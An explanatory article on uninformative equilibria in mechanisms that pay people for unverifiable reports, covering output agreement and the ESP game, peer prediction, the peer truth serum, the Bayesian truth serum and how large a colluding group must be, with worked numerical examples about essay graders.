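# Uninformative equilibria in mechanisms that pay for agreement without verification

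## What is an uninformative equilibrium?

In an uninformative equilibrium, people who are paid for their answers all ignore what they have observed, and none of them could earn more by changing strategy alone. The problem arises in schemes that pay for information nobody can check. Suppose two graders are given the same student essay, and each marks it good or bad. No teacher will look at the essay afterwards, so the payer compares the two marks and pays each grader 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. Graders who read carefully are paid only when they agree, but if both write "good" on every essay without reading it, they are paid every time.

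Information elicitation without verification is the general task of paying people for private information when the payer sees only their reports and can never check them. The term comes from Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. Sometimes there is nothing to check against because the question is about taste, as in a restaurant survey. Other times, checking would cost too much. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, mention volunteers who classify galaxies for astronomers. Large online courses in which students grade one another have the same problem.

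### Signals, reports and strategies

A participant's signal is what they privately observe about a task, which here is the impression that the essay is good or bad. Their report is what they then tell the payer. A strategy is a rule for choosing a report given each possible signal, and the choice may be random. The truthful strategy always reports the signal received. A strategy is uninformative if the distribution of its reports is the same for every signal. Always reporting "good" is uninformative, and so is reporting the result of a coin toss.

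Most of the theory assumes a common prior, meaning that before anyone sees anything, all participants share the same beliefs about how signals are distributed. In Zhang and Chen's example, hotel guests agree beforehand on how likely the hotel is to be of high rather than low quality, and on how often each kind of hotel gives good service. A guest who then gets bad service revises two beliefs, one about the hotel and one about what other guests probably experienced. A payer can use the second revision. If two signals left a participant with the same beliefs about everyone else, any given report would have the same expected payment after either one, so no payment based on other people's reports could give the participant a reason to report the two signals differently.

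A best response is a strategy that earns a participant the most, on average, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is strict if each person's best response is the only one, so anyone who changes alone earns less on average. Designers usually want honesty to be a strict equilibrium, and Waggoner and Chen use the example of a flat fee to explain why. If everyone receives the same fee whatever they answer, honesty is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by lying, but so is every other behaviour, and ticking the first box on every question is less work.

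These models assume that participants care about the payment and not about what the payer does with the answers, so they don't cover a diner who praises a restaurant to send it customers. The payment can be money, points or course marks, as long as participants want more of it.

### Output agreement and the ESP game

The graders' payment rule is a simple case of output agreement, which rewards two people according to how closely their answers match. Marks of good and bad can only match exactly or not at all. For richer answers, the payer needs a measure of distance. Waggoner and Chen give the example of two people who transcribe the same thirty seconds of speech and lose pay for every edit needed to turn one transcript into the other.

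The rule became well known through the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in 2004 in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. The game pairs strangers over the internet and shows them the same picture, but neither can see what the other types. When both have typed the same word, they score points and move on, and they have two and a half minutes to agree on as many of fifteen pictures as they can. Players are told to "think like each other" and are never asked to describe the picture. But the picture is the only thing two strangers have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it. In the game's first four months, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels for some 294,000 images. Fifteen outside raters saw six labels for each of twenty images and said that on average they would use five of the six to describe the image to someone who could not see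 it. In 2008 von Ahn and Dabbish named the general rule "output agreement".

Von Ahn and Dabbish saw from the start that a large group of players could agree, for example through a post on a popular website, to type "a" for every image. They would match instantly every time, and the labels would be worthless. Most of the designers' defences were outside the scoring rule. The server paired players at random and refused to pair two players from the same internet address. A sudden drop in the average time to agreement would reveal mass cheating, and the server could then pair the cheaters with recordings of earlier honest games. The designers also considered banning a pair from using the same word twice in a session, but noticed that players could get round this by typing "one" for the first image, "two" for the second and so on. Those reports vary from image to image but still carry no information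 about any of them. Such a word would become a label only if enough cheating pairs happened to see the same image at the same place in the sequence.

### A numerical example

A small numerical example from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the payoffs. It has two signals, 1 and 2, which can stand for "good" and "bad". The table gives the probability of each combination of signals.

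| | Peer sees 1 | Peer sees 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader sees 1** | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| **Grader sees 2** | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Before reading the essay, a grader thinks the peer will see 1 with probability 0.55. If the grader reads it and sees 1, the probability that the peer also saw 1 rises to 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.727, and the probability that the peer saw 2 is 0.273. If the grader sees 2 instead, the peer saw 2 with probability 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.667, and saw 1 with probability 0.333.

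Under output agreement, if the peer is truthful, a grader who saw 1 expects 0.727 from reporting 1 and 0.273 from reporting 2. A grader who saw 2 expects 0.667 from reporting 2 and 0.333 from reporting 1. Truthful reporting has the higher expected payment in both cases, so it is a strict equilibrium. Each grader's expected payment in this equilibrium is the probability that the two signals match, 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70.

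Suppose instead that the peer always reports 1, whatever the essay is like. The grader then earns 1 for certain by reporting 1 and nothing by reporting 2, whatever their own signal. So "always 1" is also a strict equilibrium, and it pays 1. "Always 2" is another strict equilibrium with the same pay, even though 2 is the less common signal.

If the peer tosses a fair coin to choose a report, any report the grader makes matches with probability 0.50, so the grader may as well toss a coin too. Both tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, though not a strict one. The coins must be fair because if the peer reported 1 with probability 0.55, to imitate the true frequencies, the grader would do best to report 1 every time.

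| What both graders do | Expected pay | Strict equilibrium? | Information in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 0.70 | Yes | All |
| Always report 1 | 1.00 | Yes | None |
| Always report 2 | 1.00 | Yes | None |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.50 | No | None |
| Swap: report 2 for 1 and 1 for 2 | 0.70 | Yes | All |

Because the truthful equilibrium is strict, a grader who alone stops reporting truthfully earns less. This is a weaker deterrent when the grader suspects that others have already stopped. Suppose a fraction *p* of possible peers always report 1 and the rest are truthful. A grader who saw 2 and reports it matches with probability 0.667 × (1 − *p*). Once *p* exceeds a quarter, this probability falls below one half, and the grader earns more by reporting 1 despite having seen 2.

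### When truth is not an equilibrium at all

The truthful equilibrium in the example depends on the probabilities. With two signals, output agreement supports honesty only if each signal makes it more likely than not that the peer saw the same thing, which correlation alone does not guarantee. Suppose both graders see "good" with probability 0.80, both see "bad" with probability 0.05, and each mismatch has probability 0.075. For a grader who sees a bad essay, the probability that the peer also saw a bad one rises from 0.125 to 0.40. This is still less than a half, so a grader who wants to match writes "good". The rule therefore suppresses reports of rare signals, which are often the ones a payer most wants to hear about.

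Players can also stop reporting honestly because of what they expect each other to report. Waggoner and Chen construct a case with three possible states of the world, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer is "star" in the first state and "triangle" in the other two. The first player can tell only whether the first state has occurred, and the second player can tell only whether the third has. If the third state has not occurred, the second player thinks "star" slightly more likely and honestly reports it. If the first state has not occurred, the first player knows that the answer is "triangle" but calculates that the second player will report "star" with probability 0.58, and so reports "star" too. The first player now reports "star" in every state, so the second player's best response is to do the same. The result is an uninformative equilibrium in which both players always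 report "star", which is wrong 60 per cent of the time. In the third state, both players know that it is wrong.

Both cases keep the number of possible signals small. An actual essay leaves a finer impression than good or bad, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how much that matters. In its leading example, each grader's impression is a number, the sum of a part that all graders share and a part of the grader's own, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The payer asks for "high" whenever the impression exceeds 0.1. If graders could perceive only which side of the line an essay fell on, output agreement would make them truthful. But a grader whose impression is 0.11 can calculate that the peer will be above the line with probability of only about 0.48, and so writes "low". When the graders nearest the line do this, the line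 in effect moves up, perhaps to 0.13, and the graders just above the new line then have the same reason to write "low". The drift ends only when everybody writes "low" whatever their impression. In this model, the only finite line that is an equilibrium is at exactly zero, and any small disturbance sets it drifting too. This is a theoretical result about graders who calculate finely, not an observation of real ones. It does suggest that the strict truthful equilibrium in the two-signal example depends a good deal on there being only two signals.

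### Three different complaints

People who object to uninformative equilibria may be objecting to any of three things. The first is that such an equilibrium exists. This is nearly unavoidable, since Waggoner and Chen prove that virtually every mechanism without verification has one. Existence alone may do little harm. In the example, the coin-tossing equilibrium pays 0.50 and honesty pays 0.70, so two graders who were tossing coins would both be better off if both switched to honesty.

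A more serious complaint is that the uninformative equilibrium pays more than truthful reporting. In the example, "always 1" pays 1.00 and truthful reporting pays 0.70, so the participants do best, as a group, by telling the payer nothing. Shnayder and colleagues point out that people who would have answered honestly with no incentive might start to misreport because the payments reward it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do this.

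Reading an essay takes time, while writing "good" without reading it takes none. Suppose a grader would give up 0.10 in payment to avoid reading. Truthful reporting is then worth 0.60 rather than 0.70, while always writing "good" is still worth 1.00. The effort of reading also weakens the incentive to report truthfully when nobody colludes. Against a truthful peer, a grader who writes "good" without reading will match 55 per cent of the time, and one who reads and reports truthfully will match 70 per cent of the time. Reading therefore adds at most 0.15 to the expected payment. If graders would give up more than that to avoid reading, truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

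A mechanism can resolve one of these complaints but not another. Suppose a rule cut the pay for constant answers to 0.60 and left the pay for truthful answers at 0.70. Truthful answers would pay more, but graders whose reading cost 0.15 would net only 0.55 from them, so they would still prefer not to read.

In the ESP game, players may make little effort even though their answers carry information. Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, model players who choose between thinking only of common words for a picture and searching their whole vocabulary. All matches score the same, and players want to match early. Under those assumptions, making little effort and typing the most common words first is a strict equilibrium for every distribution of word frequencies except a perfectly even one. Little effort is the best response even to a partner who is trying hard.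 The resulting words describe the picture but are the ones the payer needed least. In the same model, starting with common words becomes a losing strategy if players come to prefer matching on rare words, which a different scoring rule might bring about.

### Swapped names and coarse answers

Graders can report untruthfully without destroying information. Suppose both write "bad" for essays they judge good and "good" for essays they judge bad. Their reports match exactly when their signals do, so they earn 0.70, the same as for honesty, and this too is a strict equilibrium. This consistent swap of names is called a relabelling strategy. The reports still contain all the information in the graders' signals, and a payer who learns of the swap can reverse it. A rule based only on whether reports match must pay the same for honesty and relabelling. The payer might still notice the swap from outside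 knowledge, for instance if 55 per cent of essays ought to be good but only 45 per cent are marked good.

Coarse answers are correct and lose only some of the information, so they lie between the full truth and an uninformative report. A player who recognises a woodcock in the ESP game may well type "bird", because the partner may not know what a woodcock is. Waggoner and Chen see such answers as the typical result of output agreement. They prove that the rule always has a strict equilibrium in which both players answer according to their common knowledge, which is what both know, both know that both know, and so on. If both can tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognise a dachshund, they can settle on "dog".

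How useful this guarantee is depends on how much is common knowledge. In the grading example, only the prior is common knowledge. A grader who has seen 1 can never be sure that the peer did not see 2. So the equilibrium that the theorem guarantees is one in which graders give a constant answer whatever they see, and the truthful equilibrium exists only because the probabilities happen to favour it.

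Von Ahn and Dabbish tried to push players beyond coarse answers with taboo words. Once a pair had agreed on a label for an image, such as "man" or "picture", later pairs could not use it, which was meant to draw out something more specific. Players often chose labels that were no more specific. Jain and Parkes describe a study by Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic of Google's version of the game, in which many of the later labels were colours or synonyms of earlier ones. Weber's team built a program that used only an image's taboo words, not the image itself. On images with at least one taboo word, it agreed with its human partner 81 per cent of the time.

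## Can payments on a single question remove uninformative equilibria or make them pay less?

Output agreement pays graders for matching, and graders can match without reading anything. Waggoner and Chen prove that nearly every rule a payer could run in practice has an uninformative equilibrium if it uses only the reports on one essay. The payer can still influence which uninformative equilibria exist and how much they pay, to an extent that depends on the number of graders and on what the payer knows about their signals.

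### Why some uninformative equilibrium survives

The proof starts by removing the essays, which turns any payment rule into an ordinary game where each player picks a report and the rule converts the reports into payments. For two graders under output agreement, the payoff table has 1 where the reports match and 0 where they differ. In a Nash equilibrium, each player may pick a fixed report or randomise.

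Now suppose the graders get the essays back but all keep playing the equilibrium of the game without signals, whatever they see. A grader's signal may reveal a good deal about what the peer saw, but it reveals nothing about the peer's report, because that report no longer depends on what the peer saw. Each possible report therefore has the same expected payment as in the game without signals, so whatever was best there is still best here, after every signal. This holds for all the graders, so they are in equilibrium, and their reports carry no information because they ignore their signals.

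Conversely, if an uninformative equilibrium exists in the original setting, the same reports form a Nash equilibrium once the signals are removed, so the two sets of equilibria correspond one to one. Under output agreement, the game without signals has three Nash equilibria (both report 1, both report 2, both toss a fair coin), and these are exactly the three uninformative equilibria of the numerical example.

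A payment rule avoids uninformative equilibria only if its game without signals has no Nash equilibrium, which is rare. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) lists three conditions, any one of which guarantees an uninformative equilibrium. The first is that each participant chooses from a finite list of reports, since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. The second is that reports are something like a number between 0 and 100 and payments change smoothly with them. The third is that the rule always has some equilibrium and its payments do not depend on what participants believe. If such a rule is used with people who observe nothing, their equilibrium is uninformative because they have nothing to reveal, and the same reports are an equilibrium among people who do observe something. A contest to name the larger whole number meets none of these conditions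 and has no Nash equilibrium, but a payer would learn nothing about essays from it. In 2013 Waggoner and Chen knew of no useful mechanism without an uninformative equilibrium, and they left finding one as an open problem.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that the surviving equilibrium is one a payer could tolerate. It may require everyone to randomise in exact proportions, which strangers are unlikely to do by accident, and it may pay less than honesty. Constant answers are a bigger concern, because they are easy to find and, under output agreement, pay more than anything else.

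### What a payer can get without assumptions

Answering from common knowledge is always a strict equilibrium of output agreement because both players can work out that answer, each knows the other will give it, and any other answer would match less well. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium with answers more detailed than common knowledge allows without assumptions about what each player knows.

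The proof needs only one case. Suppose one grader can read the essay and the others cannot read the language. The others' reports cannot vary with the essay's quality, so the first grader expects the same reports from them after seeing a good essay as after seeing a bad one. Under any payment rule, a report that is best for the first grader after a good essay is therefore also best after a bad one, so honesty cannot be that grader's only best response. The obstacle is expertise, because a payer cannot use other people's reports to check something that only one person can see.

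A mechanism can therefore guarantee honest reports only by assuming that such cases don't occur. Peer prediction excludes them by assuming that different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, and it also requires the payer to know the probabilities. Mechanisms in which people predict each other's answers don't require the payer to know the probabilities, but they restrict how signals can be distributed.

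### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes treating each grader's report as a forecast of the peer's report. A report of 1 stands for the forecast that someone who saw 1 would make. A payer who knows the table of probabilities can work out that forecast and score it against the peer's actual report, so the grader never has to state a probability.

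The payer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which is a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecast matches the forecaster's real belief. A common choice is the quadratic score. If the forecast gives probability *q*(*x*) to the outcome *x* that occurs, the score pays 2*q*(*x*) minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. For someone whose real beliefs are *p*, the expected score of a forecast *q* is the sum of the squares of *p* minus the sum of the squared differences between *p* and *q*. Any difference lowers the expected score, so the best forecast is *q* = *p*.

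In the numerical example, a grader who reports 1 commits to the forecast that the peer will report 1 with probability 0.727 and 2 with probability 0.273. The squares of these probabilities sum to 0.603. If the peer reports 1, the grader earns 2 × 0.727 − 0.603 = 0.851. If the peer reports 2, the grader earns 2 × 0.273 − 0.603 = −0.058. For a grader who reports 2, the probabilities are 0.333 and 0.667, their squares sum to 0.556, and the same calculation gives the second row of the table.

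| | Peer reports 1 | Peer reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader reports 1** | 0.851 | −0.058 |
| **Grader reports 2** | 0.111 | 0.778 |

Suppose the peer is truthful. A grader who saw 1 expects 0.727 × 0.851 − 0.273 × 0.058 = 0.603 from reporting 1 and 0.293 from reporting 2. A grader who saw 2 expects 0.556 from reporting 2 and 0.245 from reporting 1. Truthful reporting is therefore a strict equilibrium, and it pays 0.55 × 0.603 + 0.45 × 0.556 = 0.58 on average. But if both graders always report 1, each earns 0.85 every time, and if both always report 2, each earns 0.78. Neither grader can gain by changing alone. For example, a grader whose peer always reports 1 would get only 0.11 for reporting 2.

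Peer prediction does solve a different problem, the suppression of rare signals. In the earlier example, a grader sees a bad essay but writes "good" to match the peer, because bad essays are rare. Under peer prediction with the quadratic score, that grader expects 0.52 from writing "bad" and 0.32 from writing "good". Writing "bad" is scored as a forecast that the peer will write "bad" with probability 0.40, which is what the grader believes. The grader even earns more if the peer disagrees (0.68) than if the peer agrees (0.28).

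Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) pointed out in a draft of the same paper that payments can also be scaled up to make effort worthwhile. In the numerical example, a grader with a truthful peer expects 0.44 from writing 1 without reading and 0.58 from reading and reporting truthfully, a gain of 0.14. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.15, doubling the payments makes reading worthwhile. But doubling also raises the advantage of "always 1" over honesty from 0.27 to 0.54, which strengthens the incentive to collude.

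### With two graders, a constant answer always pays more

With two graders, two signals and the same payment table for both, no scoring rule can make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium. Any rule that makes honesty a strict equilibrium also makes "always 1" and "always 2" equilibria. Under such a rule, a grader who saw 1 prefers to report 1, and a grader who saw 2 prefers to report 2. The only relevant difference between them is that the first thinks the peer more likely to report 1, so the advantage of reporting 1 must rise with the probability that the peer reports 1. This advantage is already positive for the grader who saw 1, so it is also positive when the peer is certain to report 1, which makes "always 1" an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to "always 2".

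It follows that when honest graders disagree, each earns less than they would have earned by switching to the peer's report. If every such payment were replaced by the higher one, honest pay would rise to 0.55 times the pay for matching on 1 plus 0.45 times the pay for matching on 2. Actual honest pay is therefore below a weighted average of what the two constant answers pay, so the better-paid constant answer must pay more than honesty. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) also note that with two participants no adjustment can make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium.

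Only one of the constant answers has to pay more than honesty. Kong and colleagues give an example in which a restaurant satisfies each customer with the same probability, drawn uniformly from between 0.4 and 0.8. Under their quadratic payments, honest customers earn about 0.52 on average, those who always say they were satisfied earn 0.71, and those who always say they were dissatisfied earn 0.36.

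A payer with two graders can avoid this problem by bringing in outside information. Waggoner and Chen credit Jurca and Faltings (2005) with the idea of adding trusted participants who always report honestly. With the quadratic payments above, most comparisons must be with a trusted participant to break a constant answer. If the other untrusted graders always report 1, a grader who saw 2 will switch to honesty only if the peer is trusted with probability above 0.70. The threshold for breaking "always 2" is 0.73. These are shares of comparisons rather than of graders, and one trusted grader can serve as the peer for several others.

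### Comparing each report with several others

With more than two graders, the payer can base payments on the whole pattern of reports. Kong and colleagues describe a series of designs by Jurca and Faltings (2007, 2009) that do this to remove equilibria. A computer searches for payments under which, in most situations, honesty is the only equilibrium that is both symmetric (everyone uses the same strategy) and pure (nobody randomises). The search requires the signal probabilities and produces a list of payments instead of a simple formula.

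A toy rule shows how this can work and what a restriction to symmetric, pure equilibria leaves out. The rule involves more than two graders, so it needs an assumption about their joint signals. Suppose half the essays are strong and half are weak, and each grader independently sees 1 with probability 0.862 on a strong essay and 0.238 on a weak one. Any two graders' signals then have the same probabilities as in the numerical example. Four graders assess each essay, and each grader's report is compared with the other three. If the three split two to one, the grader earns 1 for agreeing with the majority. If the three are unanimous, the grader earns 0.1 for disagreeing with them. All other outcomes pay nothing.

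Under this rule, honesty is a strict equilibrium. A grader who saw 1 expects 0.28 from reporting 1 and 0.18 from reporting 2, and a grader who saw 2 expects 0.37 from reporting 2 and 0.19 from reporting 1. The constant answers are no longer equilibria, because a grader whose three peers all report 1 earns 0.1 for reporting 2 and nothing for reporting 1.

Waggoner and Chen's theorem implies that some uninformative equilibrium must remain, and here such equilibria can pay more than honesty. If all four graders toss fair coins, none can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 0.39, compared with 0.32 for honesty. Another equilibrium, which is strict, has three graders always writing 1 and the fourth always writing 2. The three earn 1 each and the fourth earns 0.1, so the average is 0.78, more than twice what honesty pays. The swap of 1 and 2 also remains an equilibrium, because the rule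 treats the two answers alike. Jurca and Faltings acknowledged that their method did not cover randomised strategies and left the analysis of these as an open question. They also found that several equilibria always exist when people coordinate after seeing their signals.

Kong and colleagues classified every equilibrium of peer prediction with two positively correlated signals, including those with randomised strategies. They found between seven and nine, depending on the probabilities and the scoring rule. The numerical example with the quadratic score has nine. Four of them are honesty, swapping the two signals, and the two constant answers. In a fifth, everyone ignores their signal and reports 1 with probability 0.53. In the remaining four, graders with one signal always give the same report and graders with the other signal randomise, so their reports still carry some information.

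| Equilibrium under the quadratic score | Expected pay |
|---|---|
| Always report 1 | 0.85 |
| Always report 2 | 0.78 |
| Report truthfully | 0.58 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0.57 |
| Partly informative (four equilibria) | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Ignore the signal, report 1 with probability 0.53 | 0.42 |

In this example, honesty already pays more than everything except the constant answers. With other probabilities it may not, so Kong and colleagues first choose a scoring rule under which it does. They show that such a rule exists whenever one signal is more common than the other. If the signals are equally common, no rule can make honesty pay more than the swap.

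They then deal with the constant answers by adding a penalty that each participant pays whenever all the other participants give the same report. Participants' own reports don't affect their own penalties, so their incentives don't change and all the equilibria remain, including the constant ones. But people who collude on a constant answer now pay the penalty every time, while honest people pay it only when the others happen to agree.

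In the example of the strong and weak essays, suppose that eleven graders read each essay. If they are honest, any one grader's ten peers all agree with each other about 15 per cent of the time. A penalty of 0.35 whenever they do lowers the pay for honesty from 0.58 to 0.53. It lowers the pay for "always 1" from 0.85 to 0.50 and for "always 2" from 0.78 to 0.43. Honesty now pays the most, but only slightly more than the next best equilibrium, the swap, at 0.52. With only two graders the penalty doesn't help, because a single peer always counts as unanimous, so everyone loses 0.35 in every equilibrium.

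The design therefore requires many readings of each essay, and the payer must still know the probabilities. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 participants are enough for a question where the chance of seeing 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. That may be acceptable for restaurant reviews, but it would defeat the purpose of peer grading essays, since most teachers who use peer grading do so because they are short of readers. The result also covers only two signals, and it ranks equilibria by pay, which matters only if participants choose the equilibrium that pays them most.

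### Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

The peer truth serum is simple, like output agreement, and does not require the payer to know the graders' beliefs in advance. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes a payer who collects reports in rounds and publishes the running frequency of each answer. The payer rewards a grader only for matching a peer and divides the payment by the published frequency of the matched answer, so a match on a rare answer earns more than a match on a common one.

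If the published frequencies are the true ones, 0.55 and 0.45, a match on 1 pays 1/0.55 = 1.82 and a match on 2 pays 1/0.45 = 2.22. A grader who saw 1 expects 0.727 × 1.82 = 1.32 from reporting 1 and 0.61 from reporting 2. A grader who saw 2 expects 1.48 from reporting 2 and 0.61 from reporting 1. Honest reporting is therefore a strict equilibrium, and it pays 0.40/0.55 + 0.30/0.45 = 1.39 on average.

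Honesty is an equilibrium only if observing an answer raises its estimated probability by a larger factor than that of any other answer. Faltings and colleagues call this the self-predicting condition. A customer who gets a bad sample of a popular product may still believe that most buyers are satisfied, as long as the sample raises the customer's estimate of dissatisfaction by a larger factor than that of any other answer. With two positively correlated signals the condition always holds, so the rule also supports honest reports of rare "bad" essays, which output agreement suppresses. With more answers it can fail, for instance if seeing four stars raises the probability of five stars by a larger factor than that of four.

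Peer prediction requires everyone to revise their beliefs in the same way, because the payer has to compute the revised beliefs. Faltings and colleagues know of no scenario where this requirement is reasonable. The peer truth serum lets people revise their beliefs differently, provided they start from the same prior and satisfy the condition. The published frequencies must also be close to that prior, but they need not match it exactly. In the numerical example, honesty remains an equilibrium as long as the published frequency of 1 is between 0.333 and 0.727.

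The payment for constant answers depends on whether the payer updates the published frequencies. If the frequencies stay fixed, "always 1" pays 1.82 and "always 2" pays 2.22, both well above the 1.39 for honesty, and the rarer answer is now the better one to collude on. If the payer updates the frequencies and everyone keeps reporting 1, the published frequency of that answer approaches 100% and the payment falls toward 1, which is less than honesty pays. Amounts in the table below can be compared within a column but not between columns, because each rule has its own scale.

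| What both graders do | Output agreement | Peer prediction | Peer truth serum, fixed frequencies | Peer truth serum, updated frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Always report 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Always report 2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.39 |

The last column gives the payments after the frequencies have settled, which takes time. Suppose the payer has 100 honest reports, 45 of them 2s, when everyone starts reporting 2. "Always 2" pays more than honesty until the frequency of 2 passes 0.717, which takes about 95 more reports. Faltings and colleagues assume that each person takes part only once, so the early colluders never face the lower payments they caused.

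Participants could still get around the updated rule by coordinating. Everyone can see the published frequencies, so they could all report whichever answer is currently less common. Their reports would always match, the frequencies would stay near one half, and each match would pay about 2 indefinitely. Nobody could gain by changing their report alone, and the reports would contain no information about the essays. Faltings and colleagues exclude such schemes by assuming that participants may lie but do not collude. The updated rule therefore works against people who lazily repeat one answer, but much less well against people who can agree on a plan. Rules that compare reports across several tasks try to estimate the frequencies from the same participants' other answers.

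### How large must a colluding group be?

Real collusion usually involves only some of the participants, such as a group of friends or a message board. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate how large such a group must be to profit under peer prediction. They assume that members agree on their strategies before seeing their signals and cannot share the signals afterwards, that everyone outside the group stays honest, and that each participant's payment is averaged over comparisons with all the others.

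Colluders who always give the same answer gain when the rule compares them with each other and lose when it compares them with honest people. Small groups lose overall because their members are mostly compared with honest people. Han and colleagues prove that there is an exact group size at which collusion becomes profitable, and that if neither constant answer is profitable at a given size, no other joint plan is either. Their example has 100 participants and uses the quadratic score. Two thirds of the signals are "high", and a participant expects a peer to have the same signal with probability 0.8 after seeing "high" and 0.6 after seeing "low". Honest participants earn 0.627 on average, while forty colluders who always report "high" earn about 0.68 each. By the formula in their theorem, the smallest group that profits has 28 members, although their worked example gives 27. Switching to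 a logarithmic score raises this minimum by one.

More cautious colluders need a larger group. Someone who joined the group of forty and then saw a "low" signal would expect 0.484 from keeping to the plan, compared with 0.52 if everyone had stayed honest. Han and colleagues also analyse groups whose members join only if they would not regret it whatever signal they saw. The smallest such group that succeeds has 45 members.

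In the example with 100 graders, the same formula shows that a group that always reports 1 needs at least 35 members. The number is also 35 under plain output agreement, so by this measure the quadratic score adds no protection. Other scoring rules can do a little better, but making one constant answer less profitable tends to make the other more profitable. The formulas of Han and colleagues imply that, with two signals, the share of colluders needed cannot be much above the difference between the two beliefs about the peer, which here is 0.727 − 0.333, or 39 per cent. When signals are only weakly related, that difference is small, so a small group is enough.

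Even these thresholds may be too high, because they assume that graders outside the group don't change their behaviour. Once 30 of the 100 graders always report 1, an honest grader who sees 2 earns more by reporting 1. A group of 30 would lose slightly at first, but the others would have a reason to follow, and once enough of them did, everyone who reported 1 would earn more than before.

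## Does it help to ask people what others will answer?

To use peer prediction, a payer needs to know how common each answer is and how answers are related. Participants already have beliefs about this, so a payer who doesn't know can ask them. Such a payer has to ask something beyond "is the essay good?" anyway to guarantee that honesty is a strict equilibrium. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that Radanovic and Faltings had proved that no mechanism can guarantee this if it collects only answers and does not know the prior.

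### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and forecasts what share of people will give each possible answer. The payer then calculates two scores.

The information score rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. If a share *x* of people give an answer, and *y* is the geometric mean of people's forecasts of that share, everyone who gave that answer scores ln(*x*/*y*). The prediction score rewards accurate forecasts. It is the sum of *x* ln(*p*/*x*) over all the answers, where *p* is the share the person forecast for each answer. The sum is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The payer multiplies this sum by a positive weight, alpha, and adds it to the information score.

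A popular answer can therefore score badly. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) describes a survey that asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Only 33 per cent correctly said no, but this was more than the 23 per cent that respondents had predicted on average, so "no" earned a positive information score.

Honest people expect their own answer to be surprisingly common because they treat their signal as evidence about everyone else's. In the numerical example, a grader who saw 1 expects 72.7 per cent of the others to report 1. Graders who saw 2 will forecast only 33.3 per cent, so the grader who saw 1 expects the average forecast to be lower than 72.7 per cent. The same reasoning applies to rare signals. In the earlier example where only one essay in eight looks bad, a grader who sees a bad one expects 40 per cent of the others to agree,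 while those who saw a good one forecast about 9 per cent. The grader therefore expects "bad" to be more common than the average forecast, even though it is probably still the minority answer.

The information scores below are for the earlier case, in which half the essays are strong and half are weak, with a very large number of honest graders.

| | Share reporting 1 | Geometric mean of forecasts for 1 | Score for reporting 1 | Score for reporting 2 |
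|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong essay** | 0.862 | 0.653 | 0.28 | −0.81 |
| **Weak essay** | 0.238 | 0.401 | −0.52 | 0.35 |

A grader who saw 1 puts the probability that the essay is strong at 0.784, and so expects 0.10 from reporting 1 and −0.56 from reporting 2. A grader who saw 2 expects 0.17 from reporting 2 and −0.40 from reporting 1. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, with an average information score of 0.134.

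The argument assumes that there are enough people for the actual shares of each answer to reveal the state of the world, and that these people have a common prior. It also assumes that their signals are independent once the state is fixed, so that graders of a strong essay agree only because the essay is strong. Different signals must lead to different forecasts. The payer needs to know only the list of possible answers.

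### What uninformative answers earn

Suppose all the graders ignore the essay, report 1 with probability 0.55 and forecast that 55 per cent of reports will be 1. The actual share matches the forecasts, so both answers have an information score of ln(1), which is zero, and everyone's prediction score is also zero. A grader who changes answers still scores zero, and one who changes the forecast scores less, so this is an uninformative equilibrium, though graders earn nothing in it.

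Everyone also scores zero if they all report 1 and forecast that 100 per cent of people will do the same. But a lone dissenter who reports 2 gets an infinite score, because the formula divides the share of people who gave that answer, 1/*n* in a group of *n*, by the share predicted, which is zero. The constant answer is therefore not an equilibrium under the formula as it stands.

No payer can use a formula with infinite scores. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) describes Prelec's version for finite groups, which leaves a person's own answer out of the count and adds one imaginary answer of each kind. If 100 graders all report 1, the count is 99 per cent for 1 and 1 per cent for 2. If they also forecast exactly those percentages, both answers score zero, so the constant answer pays nothing but is now an equilibrium, because nobody gains by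 changing.

In a large group, any uninformative strategy has the same result. If reports don't depend on signals, everyone can predict the share of each answer, so no answer can be surprisingly common.

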